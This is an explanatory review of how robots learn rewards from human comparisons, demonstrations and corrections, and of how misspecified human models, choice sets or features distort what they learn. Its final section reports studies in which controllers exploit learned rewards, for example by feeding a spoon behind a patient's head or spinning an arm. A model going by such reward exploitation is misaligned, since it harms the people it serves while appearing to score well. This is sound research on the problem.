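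Rewording the question is the easiest method to apply. The researchers asked people which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making", instead of which they preferred. The effects were small and not always as intended. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to focus people on expected outcomes significantly shifted their answers towards the regret model.

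In most cases these methods also led to better learned rewards, although the researchers judged this from graphs without a statistical test. The main exception was the group trained on total reward in the original game, whose answers fitted the total-reward model more closely but produced poor learned rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor rewards to gaps in what total reward can reveal. Getting people to follow a model therefore isn't enough if the model is a poor basis for learning. The experiments involved only gridworlds, so the methods' effect on teaching a physical robot is unknown.

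### Is the person acting normally or teaching?

People may act differently when they know a robot is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a literal person, who simply does the task well, from a pedagogic one, who chooses actions that teach the robot as much as possible.

In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is not allowed, both stay on the pavement.

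Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.50 that the grass is allowed and then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, its belief drops to 0.33. If it assumes a pedagogic person, its belief drops to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. So if the grass is allowed and the person was just walking, assuming a pedagogic person makes the robot certain of something false. The opposite error is milder, because a robot that interprets a teacher literally still moves towards the right answer, only too slowly.

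Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds for every task in which the person and the robot share a goal. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person's teaching is aimed at a literal robot. With a literal person, a pedagogic robot, which assumes it is being taught, does no better than a literal robot, because it has the wrong model of the person. A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, and that people's attempts to teach don't make the outcome worse.

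Real demonstrations gave the literal robot even more of an advantage. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each person moved through a gridworld with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some people knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's score would add to their own bonus. Even when the demonstrators knew this, the literal robot was at least as accurate as the pedagogic one, although the difference wasn't significant.

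One reason is that people don't all teach the same way. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

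A model that mixed both kinds of behaviour helped the pedagogic robot predict people's actions much better but did not improve its guesses about the reward. A model can predict most of a route correctly and still be wrong about the one turn that distinguishes two rewards.

### When people step in, and when they don't

When people correct a robot, it also has to interpret when they step in. Wang's method of learning from the moments before a correction assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting worse until the person stepped in. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, the robot can treat not being stopped as approval. Both interpretations depend on how closely people watch the robot and how much bad behaviour they tolerate.

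*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot's own behaviour affects how people correct it. Sixty people each supervised a Kinova arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% of the time for the other half. Its movements were either direct, exaggerated to make the destination obvious early (legible), or misleading. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed script.

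People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the competent robot and correct it later. With direct movements, people stepped in when the competent robot had 14% of its path left, compared with 5% for the incompetent one, and with legible movements the figures were 16% and 4%. There was no clear difference with misleading movements. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Their statistical tests treated each correction as independent, although each person gave many, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values imply.

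If this pattern holds, a correction's timing means different things for different robots, and its meaning could change as a single robot learns. An arm that starts out clumsy may travel almost to the wrong hole before anyone steps in, so the path leading up to the correction contains a long stretch of bad behaviour that nobody objected to. Wang and colleagues advise giving that part of the path less weight and relying more on the correction itself.

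The paper also reports that people missed 11% of the incompetent robot's failures and only 3% of the competent robot's. These figures conflict with others in the paper. Without correction, the incompetent robot would have failed 48 times per person and succeeded 16 times. Missing 11% of those failures would mean that about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures, but the paper gives 4%. The numbers would roughly agree if the labels for the two robots were swapped, which would reverse the finding.

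Losey and colleagues make a related assumption, that people trade effort against precision. Wang and colleagues found that corrections involving more effort were more precise, but the relationship was weak in every condition.

Late corrections are a problem even when the robot copies the person's actions without learning a reward from them. If someone takes the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road. Zhu, Meger and Dudek saw this happen in simulated driving, where supervisors sometimes reacted too slowly or waited to see if the car would recover (*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, 2026).

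Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor afterwards how late each intervention was, on a scale from 1 (after a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). These labels make it possible to compare stretches of robot behavior. If a supervisor stepped in at level 3, the errors just before must have added up to more than the threshold for that level. If a supervisor applying level 3 or a stricter level let another stretch pass, its errors must have stayed below that threshold, so the first stretch was worse. A Bradley–Terry model learns a cost function from these pairs, and the controller then learns both to copy the supervisor and to avoid high-cost situations.

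On a simulated highway, 34% of the resulting drives ended in a crash or similar failure, compared with 85% when the controller only copied the supervisor's actions and 100% with a method that assumes people step in promptly. The labels helped, because replacing them with the level of delay that the researchers had asked for raised the failure rate from 34% to 58%. The advantage over copying was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and at an intersection (40% against 45%).

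To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid only by copying, using equal amounts of data with different delays. Its average reward was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones. All the tests were in simulation, and the highway result took more than 2,200 interventions, so they don't yet show that a few late corrections can teach a physical robot.

### One reward or several?

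A robot that learns from several people often treats their answers as coming from one person. Suppose two members of a household care only about spills and a third cares only about the laptop. If all three answer reliably, two thirds of their answers favour the level path that passes over the keyboard. At β = 1, the robot uses the formula to fit these answers to a single person who values uprightness slightly more than clearance, by 0.69, and so mistakes a clear disagreement for a mild preference.

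Learning a separate reward for each person avoids this but leaves less data for each. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that people with similar preferences share a reward. They also want to limit the number of rewards because, in the United States, a powered exoskeleton for medical use needs safety validation, and validating a different controller for every patient would be a heavy burden.

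Their method starts from recorded movements that each person has labelled good or bad:

1. It trains a network on everyone's recordings to predict how each action changes the robot's state. This step ignores the labels, so mistakes in them can't affect it.
2. It assigns each person to the group whose current reward best explains their labels.
3. It refits each group's reward to its members' labels, giving a small weight to everyone else's so that a small group doesn't overfit.
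4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then trains one controller for each group.

Kim and colleagues tested this with four simulated walking or running robots and 30 simulated users, who each gave 50 or 100 labels. At 50 labels per user, each reward would be based on 50 labels if every user had their own, 300 if users were split into five equal groups, and 1,500 if all users shared one. Using three or five groups generally satisfied users better than individual rewards or one shared reward did, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. The advantage mostly held when 16% or 28% of the labels were changed to imitate human error.

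Individual rewards should compare better with group rewards as each person gives more labels, so the best number of groups depends on how much feedback is available. The simulated users were also easier to group than real people would be, because they all judged the same three features and used the same threshold for calling a movement good. Two real people with the same priorities might give different labels because one is stricter, and the method has no separate term for strictness. It also gives each person one fixed reward, which wouldn't suit someone whose priorities change from day to day.

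## How wrong can the model of the person be before the learned reward fails?

No formula captures exactly how people choose, so every robot that learns from people uses a model of them that is somewhat wrong. Published results seem to conflict on how much this matters. Some suggest that the error in the learned reward stays in proportion to the error in the model, while others show that a slight error in the model can ruin the reward. Most of the conflict comes from differences in which rewards the robots considered possible and how wrong their models were.

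### A short-sighted person on the ice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism and short-sightedness. One of their test worlds is a five-by-five grid of ice with two squares that give a reward. Falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10, and one move in five slips sideways.

Suppose the far square is worth 4, and the robot doesn't know whether the near square is worth 1 or 0. A rational person detours around a hole to the far square in both cases, so the robot learns nothing about the near one. A person who looks only five moves ahead goes to the near square if it is worth 1. If the robot knows that the person is short-sighted, it can tell from their route how much the near square is worth.

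The same route misleads a robot that assumes noisy rationality, because a noisy-rational person would normally choose the near square only if its reward were almost as large as the far one's. A rough calculation can treat the route as one choice between two rewards, with the robot initially assigning equal probability to the near square's reward being 1 (the true value) or 4. After the robot sees the route, the probability it assigns to the true value falls from 0.50 to 0.09 at β = 1, and to less than one in a trillion at β = 10, the value Chan and colleagues used to test this assumption.

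In small random worlds, robots that wrongly assumed the person was noisily rational also often ended up with worse beliefs than if they had ignored the person. Fitting β might have reduced the error, as it did for short-sighted demonstrators in the earlier gridworld experiments. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than the noisy-rational model.

When the robot knew the person's bias exactly, it could learn more from behaviour with seven of the eight kinds of bias than from rational behaviour. Even random slips can help. If the robot knows β, it can work out how much better one option is from whether the person picks it 73% or 95% of the time, whereas a person who always picks the better option shows only which one is better.

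In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards (2 bits of uncertainty), a driver who planned three steps ahead revealed 1 bit of information about their reward, because they left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so they revealed almost nothing.

These gains occurred when each bias was at its most helpful strength, and many other strengths made learning worse. The gains also required a precise model of the bias, which nobody has for a real person.

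### What a small error can do

Short-sightedness is a large departure from noisy rationality. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied what happens to the learned reward when the model of the person is almost right. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as its probabilities move away from the true ones.

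The first result is a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose demonstrations lead the robot to a badly wrong reward. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The robot sees them pick 1 and infers that they like high numbers. In fact they like low numbers but have a billionfold attraction to a band around 1 so narrow that it hardly affects their overall behaviour.

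This person would rarely give the misleading demonstration, because they can land in the band only about once in 2,000 choices if the divergence is to stay at 0.01. In their proof, Hong and colleagues choose the quirk to fit demonstrations the robot has already seen, and they consider such a case unlikely in practice.

Their second result rules out such quirks by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward's weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a weight rises can't become more likely again later. Then

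average of ‖learned w − true w‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the model's average KL divergence in the situations the person encounters. The bound is linear in D, but it limits the squared distance between the weights. Cutting the model's error to a quarter therefore only halves the guaranteed distance.

The published proof has a gap because it treats the person's actions as if they came from someone with the learned reward. With unlimited data, the bound still follows if the robot's own model is log-concave, which a designer can check. But log-concavity can fail even in simple tasks, such as Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid, where moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

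In their experiments, the error in the learned reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the person. They simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping in a gridworld, discounted the future too heavily, misjudged the thrust of a lunar lander, or were still learning to fly it. They also trained a controller to imitate ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching landing pads off to one side. The robot inferred the pad's position more accurately as its model of the person moved from near-perfect flying towards this controller.

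This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each experiment involved inferring a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. In the test with human data, the researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct answer, whereas a designer trying to improve a model might fix one error and introduce another.

### What it means for a model to be robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter test. Suppose the robot has watched the person long enough to know their behaviour exactly. It could then adopt any reward that would produce this behaviour under its model of the person. The model is robust to an error if every reward the robot could adopt is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best behaviour or, more strictly, if they rank all possible behaviour in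 the same order.

By the strict standard, the noisy-rational model is robust only to a wrong β, which changes just the reward's scale. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so this is consistent with the earlier finding that overestimating β is dangerous when conclusions are drawn after a few answers.

If the robot only has to find the best behaviour, the noisy-rational model tolerates much more error. The person can make any pattern of mistakes, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best action most often. The perfectly rational model tolerates no error, even by this weaker standard. If the actions the person chooses aren't exactly the set of best actions, the robot infers the wrong set.

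None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose a reward adds 950 at the start of every second the mug spends above the sink and subtracts 1,000 at the end of it. For someone who discounts by 0.95 per second, the two amounts cancel, so they don't affect behaviour and no demonstration can reveal whether they are part of the reward. The same would be true if both amounts were a thousand times larger. At a discount of 0.90, the later loss is worth only 900, so each second above the sink earns a net 50. A robot that learned the reward with the first discount and planned with the second might keep the mug there.

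A wrong belief about what actions lead to (wrong dynamics) causes the same problem. Suppose the person knows that a fast swing spills coffee 10% of the time. Adding 90 to the reward for a spill and subtracting 10 for no spill then leaves the average reward for a fast swing unchanged. If the robot thinks spills happen 20% of the time, the same changes raise that average by 10.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that even mild errors in the discount rate or the model of the dynamics can cause very large errors in the reward. It replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of distance between rewards. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate or model of the dynamics would lead to nearly correct behaviour.

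### Why the results differ

Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. In the sink example, infinitely many rewards explain the same behaviour, and Skalse and Abate judge the robot by the worst of them. They also criticise measuring error by the distance between weights, since doubling every weight increases the distance without changing the best behaviour.

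The range of possible rewards also explains why Chan and colleagues' robots could often tolerate errors in the assumed strength of a bias. In the random worlds, a robot chose among 64 rewards, each of which gave one of four payoffs to each of three states. None of them could represent a large gain followed by a large loss above a sink. Skalse and Abate confirm that restricting the possible rewards can remove failures of this kind. Using only four weights in the mug task offers similar protection, although a short list may leave out a feature the person cares about. A neural network that assigns a reward to every state and action can represent many more wrong rewards.

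Hong and colleagues also derive a bound for a wrong discount rate, but it offers little reassurance. With A actions, rewards of at most R, and discounts of γ₁ for the person and γ₂ for the robot, the model's error is at most

2AR × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

The gridworld has five actions and a largest reward of 3. If the person discounts by 0.95 and the robot assumes 0.98, the bound on the model's error is 900. A model that assumed people pick among the five actions at random could never have an error above 1.6, so the bound is too loose to show that a slightly wrong discount is tolerable. The evidence for that comes from the experiments, where the robot had only one unknown number to infer.

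### What carries over to comparisons

These theorems concern demonstrations, but some of the reasoning also applies to comparisons. If the robot has unlimited answers and its weights can grow or shrink freely, a wrong β still only rescales the learned reward. A robot that assumes the person always answers correctly still rules out the true weights after one wrong answer.

People's mistaken beliefs about dynamics, such as optimism, matter less when they compare complete paths, because they have already seen both outcomes. A wrong discount matters only if the person weights later moments differently than the robot assumes. Both errors matter more if people judge short clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, because regret depends on the best reward still achievable.

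Hong and colleagues' bound carries over when the reward is linear and the questions vary every feature. The logarithm of the Bradley–Terry formula curves downwards as the weights change, so a small error in predicted answers causes only a limited error in the weights. Suppose one weight is truly 1, and the robot expects the person to answer a question correctly 73% of the time, but the person does so only 66% of the time. With unlimited answers, the robot learns a weight of 0.66, which is about a third too low but has the right sign.

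The guarantee for people who choose the best option most often does not carry over. Suppose a person compares three mug paths equally often, with these results:

| Comparison | Person picks the first path | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 39% |
| A or C | 55% | 71% |
| B or C | 95% | 79% |

The person prefers path A to both B and C, but the robot ranks B first however many answers it gets. The Bradley–Terry model gives each path a single reward, fitted to match the path's total number of wins, and B wins more often than A overall because it beats C so easily. This could happen if A's advantages are real but hard to see on video. A flexible noisy-rational model of demonstrations avoids this problem because it can match any set of action probabilities in each situation.

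### Misjudging which options the person had

To learn from a demonstration, the robot must also guess the choice set, which is the set of options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes they saw both packets wrongly concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

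Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four gridworlds with lava and tested five kinds of error in the robot's assumed choice set. The table shows the average reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Each figure comes from 24 cases, and a negative number means the error helped.

| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option in either set? | Average loss |
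|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's options and others | No | 2.06 |

The first two averages are exact opposites because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. An individual robot can still have the harmful version of the error.

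The worst failures, with a loss of up to 24.7, are in the last row and occur when the person's demonstration is the worst option in the robot's set. Someone who can choose only between two long routes through lava picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set omits the rejected route and adds shorter, safer ones, the robot infers that the person wants a long walk through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, so that it includes whatever the person rejected.

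Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. Their example is a person who tries to keep a cup of coffee upright with a joystick but can't avoid spilling most of it. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee.

If a person always picks the best available option, a robot that assumes they had more options than they did can provably become certain of the wrong reward. If the robot instead leaves out some of the options the person had, at worst it learns nothing. The person's choice is the best in the full set, so it is also the best in any smaller set that includes it, and the robot never rules out the true reward.

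The two recommendations suit different people. A large choice set does little harm if the person can produce the best option, since it includes the alternatives they rejected. If they can't, as with the joystick, it also includes better options that were never available to them. In Freedman and colleagues' results, assuming too few options led to an average loss of 0.04, while assuming too many led to a loss of 0.23 when the person couldn't produce the best option. That difference is small compared with the variation between cases, so the figures are only suggestive.

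The results on confidence also seem to conflict. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that overestimating the person's options makes the robot overconfident, while Freedman and colleagues found that it tended to make the robot less confident. Both can happen when the person's choices are noisy. In the first worked example of the mug task, adding a second keyboard route raised belief in the laptop hypothesis from 0.73 to 0.79. Adding a second tilted route instead would lower it to 0.67, because the person would then appear to have passed over an equally good way to avoid the laptop.

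To build a smaller choice set, Jonnavittula and Losey start with the person's demonstrations and add versions with small random changes, or with fewer or steadier joystick commands. Most of these versions spill more coffee than the originals, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. The robot can't wait for the person to demonstrate the worse options. If the person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

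Ten people tested this method by teaching a Franka arm three tasks with a joystick. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly, for example by linking the arm's movement to its rotation so that the cup tilted. The method learned more accurate rewards than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and participants rated it higher (p < 0.01). However, these handicaps fit the method's assumption that people are doing the best they can. If someone tilts a cup on purpose, the robot may wrongly correct the tilt.

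Comparisons largely avoid the problem, although the robot can still go wrong if the person watches only one of the two options.

### Modelling habits and learning biases

The noisy-rational model treats repeated choices as independent, but people have habits. Suppose a robot starts out thinking that path A is equally likely to be better or worse than path B by 1 unit of reward, then sees someone take A four days in a row. At β = 1, four independent choices would raise its belief that A is better to 0.98. If the person chose once and then followed a habit, the evidence may justify only 0.73.

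Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model people as choosing a policy, a complete rule for how to act in every situation:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Laidlaw and Dragan assume that a person is more likely to have a good policy than a poor one, but that a person with a poor policy keeps following it. As the robot watches the person, it uses Bayes' rule to work out which policy the person has. The number of possible policies is enormous, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate a varied range of good ones.

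On recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the noisy-rational model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy model used data only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes, but did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games.

This experiment tested the model's predictions when the reward was already known. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the model to improve reward learning too, but leave testing this to future work. They also warn that it may fail for people whose behavior is far from optimal, because it still assumes that good policies are much more likely than bad ones.

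Another approach is to learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the biases and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt ran into serious practical difficulties. According to Chan and colleagues, the method did only slightly better than assuming noisy rationality, and Shah and colleagues blamed this on neural-network planning being less reliable than exact planning.

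Another difficulty, which better networks can't remove, is that different combinations of goals and biases can produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the biases together from the same behaviour always allows degenerate solutions, even when the algorithm prefers simple explanations. Someone who keeps spilling coffee might want to spill it and be good at it, or want to keep it in the cup and always choose the worst movement. More spills fit both explanations equally well. The robot can tell the two apart if it knows the goal in advance, for example by asking the person to keep the cup level and then watching them.

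## What happens when the robot looks at the wrong features of the task?

A person can answer every question correctly, exactly as the robot's model expects, and still teach it the wrong reward, because the robot measures the wrong things. If it lacks a feature the person cares about, it attributes their answers to a feature it does have. It may also learn a spurious feature, one that accompanied good behaviour during training but wasn't the reason for it. Rewards with a short list of features are most exposed to the first failure, and neural networks with many inputs to the second. (Features that the robot has but the person neglected in teaching are a separate problem.)

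### A push the robot can't explain

Suppose a robot measures only two features, speed and height above the table. Its arm is about to carry a mug over a laptop, and a person pushes it away. The push is mostly sideways, but it also lifts the arm slightly, which raises the path's height score from 0.5 to 0.6. With α = 0.5, the correction rule described earlier raises the weight on height by 0.05. The sideways movement changes no weight because neither feature measures it. Next time, the arm crosses the laptop a little higher, so the person pushes again. After ten such pushes, the weight on height has risen by 0.5, but the arm still carries the mug over the laptop.

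Updating only the feature that changed most doesn't help, because that feature is height. Keeping a full belief over the weights doesn't help either, because Bayes' rule still raises the probability of whichever reward explains the push least badly.

### Testing whether any reward fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has the robot estimate β together with the weights. If a demonstration is close to the best path under some set of weights, a high β fits it well. If it is mediocre under every set of weights, the best fit is a β near zero, which treats the demonstration as random. A low β for every reward the robot can represent therefore suggests that none of them is right.

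Checking every reward is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Suppose the person pushes 1 unit up and 4 units sideways, and only the upward part affects a known feature. The smallest push with the same effect on that feature is 1 unit up, so the difference in the formula is 17 − 1 = 16. If the sideways part had been only 0.5 units, the difference would be 0.25 and the estimated β would be 64 times as high.

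When β is low for every reward, a robot working jointly with the person can stop and ask what they meant. A robot that is assisting someone can ignore the input and carry on, though that seems unwise if they were pushing the arm away from something fragile. A robot can also learn less from the push by multiplying the usual change in the weights by p, the probability that the push was about something the robot can represent. Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct, then used their pushes to relate p to the estimated β.

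In an experiment on demonstrations, 12 other people guided a JACO arm carrying a cup. When they avoided a laptop, which was one of the robot's features, ten of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for the correct weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of its features, β was low for every set of weights. From a different starting position, however, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The test can therefore miss the problem when the missing feature is correlated with a known one.

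In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm as it learned. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated every push as reliable (p = 0.001). When no feature was missing, the two didn't differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning in the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. That makes sense, because ignoring a push about the angle of the cup protects the other weights, but the robot still learns nothing about the angle.

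A low β can also have other causes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* uses the same test to decide when the robot should ask for help. If β is low, the robot asks the person for feature traces, which are short movements along which the missing feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

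Each trace yields many comparisons, because every position should score higher on the feature than all later ones. Ten traces of 20 positions each give 1,900 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula. Traces show what the feature is but not how much weight the person gives it, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes them as purely supplementary. The robot gets the weight by reinterpreting the original push with the new feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to demonstrations, with the person teaching each feature separately before showing the whole task.

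Methods that use traces assume that the person knows what the robot is missing. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a way to learn an extra feature from ordinary comparisons. Fifteen people each answered 100 questions about simulated driving, and a neural network added one feature to four that the researchers had written by hand. On 75 new questions, the extra feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose answers the original four features predicted best.

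The drives in these new questions were optimised for various mixtures of the four hand-written features. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether the learned feature still works on the different drives it would encourage.

### Learning without a list of features

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train three neural networks to map the robot's state directly to a reward, without a feature list, and average their outputs. The state can include the positions of the arm and the objects, but the networks can learn about a laptop only if its position is among their inputs.

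All three kinds of feedback become comparisons for the Bradley–Terry formula:

- **Demonstration:** the person's path ranks above smooth random distortions of it.
- **Correction:** the corrected segment ranks above the robot's original segment and above distortions of the correction.
- **Preference:** the chosen path ranks above the rejected one, with no distortions.

Distorting a demonstration gives the robot many comparisons from a single movement, but the robot has to treat any departure from what the person did as worse. If someone can't reach across the table, every demonstration stops short, and the robot learns to stop there too. Mehta and Losey suggest that preferences could reveal such a bias, since the person can still recognise a path that goes all the way across.

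The robot treats the three networks as a sample of possible rewards and chooses its questions by information gain. It then searches directly for the path with the highest learned reward, which avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning while a person is within reach of the arm.

Fifteen people tested the method on a real Franka arm, in three groups of five. One group taught it to carry a cup low over a table, another to keep away from the person, and the third to scoop and pour. Each participant used four learning methods, none of which had any predefined features, and gave six inputs to each:

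| Method | Demonstrations | Corrections | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copying the person's actions | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial reward learning | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A method developed for Atari games | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Mehta and Losey's method came significantly closer to the ideal behaviour than all three alternatives when the robot had to avoid the person. On the other two tasks, it significantly beat the adversarial and Atari methods but not copying. Participants rated it the best learner and preferred it to the adversarial and Atari methods for future use, but they didn't find it significantly easier. Teaching and learning together took about ten minutes with this method and with copying, and more than 15 with the other two, which may partly explain the preference.

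The study shows that a real robot arm can learn a simple task from six inputs without hand-written features. It doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method, because only one of the four robots received all three kinds of feedback. In a simulation with 15 artificial teachers, Mehta and Losey's method did significantly worse when it received only one or two kinds, so part of the advantage probably came from combining them.

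### When more answers make the robot worse

Mehta and Losey made the comparison with a robot that had a feature list in simulation, because the study did not include one. They generated 500 artificial people who cared to different degrees about three features: distance from a bowl, height above the table and distance from a ball. Each artificial person gave one demonstration and answered ten comparison questions.

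DemPref learns a reward from a demonstration, then refines it with comparisons. It beat Mehta and Losey's networks when it had all three features. When one feature was removed, it did worse than the networks, and its behaviour deteriorated as the person answered more questions. The demonstration had given it a rough but usable reward, which the comparisons then made worse.

Suppose that in the mug task the person cares only about avoiding the laptop, and height is the only feature the robot knows. In seven out of ten questions, the path that avoids the laptop is also the higher one. The person answers all ten correctly, so they choose the higher path seven times. If the robot is deciding between "prefers high" and "prefers low", with a reward gap of 1 in each question and β = 1, its belief in "prefers high" rises from 0.50 to 0.98, even though the person doesn't care about height.

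Other simulations had similar results. Ten simulated people taught a robot arm to stay near a table, avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright, using 20 demonstrations and corrections. When the robot had every relevant feature, the feature-based methods did at least as well as the networks. When it had only the distance to the goal, the networks did better on the laptop and cup tasks. On the table task, they did better than *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, but their advantage over a method that assumes a complete feature list wasn't significant. When the robot had no features, the networks did best on all three tasks.

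*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* performed worse than the networks here, even with ten extra feature traces for each missing feature. In its own experiments, it needed much less human input than a network trained on demonstrations and learned rewards that generalised better. The results don't contradict each other, because the two papers compared it with different alternatives, but they leave open when teaching a feature explicitly is worth the effort.

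### Rewards that predict the answers and still fail

Giving a reward model more measurements makes it less likely that a relevant one is missing, but it also adds irrelevant ones that the model could use to predict preferences. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots and answers. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task, which would take a person about 58 hours at four seconds each. They then trained one controller on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

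| Task | New answers predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing controller a higher score than the successful one. This shows that the reward caused the low success rates, rather than poor training of the controller.

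In the feeding task, the robot should minimise the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The network instead learned to minimise the signed difference between their positions, which is positive in front of the face and negative behind it. Under either rule, a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores worse than one at the mouth. A spoon 20 cm behind the head scores worst by distance but best by signed difference. Hardly any training trajectories went behind the head, so the two rules gave almost the same rewards on the training data. When the controller searched for the highest reward, it found the region behind the head, where the rules differ.

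In a reaching task, a robot arm folded up and spun. Fast-moving joints had been slightly more common in high-reward states during training, and spinning moved the joints far faster than anything in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion and compares it to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent learns to run right instead of getting the coin.

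### What makes the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues varied several conditions:

- **Irrelevant inputs:** Removing joint angles, joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward really does depend on.
- **Wrong answers:** A simulated person with β = 1 gave the wrong answer in just under 3% of comparisons. Prediction accuracy stayed high, but the controller's performance collapsed, and adding more of these comparisons seemed to make it worse.
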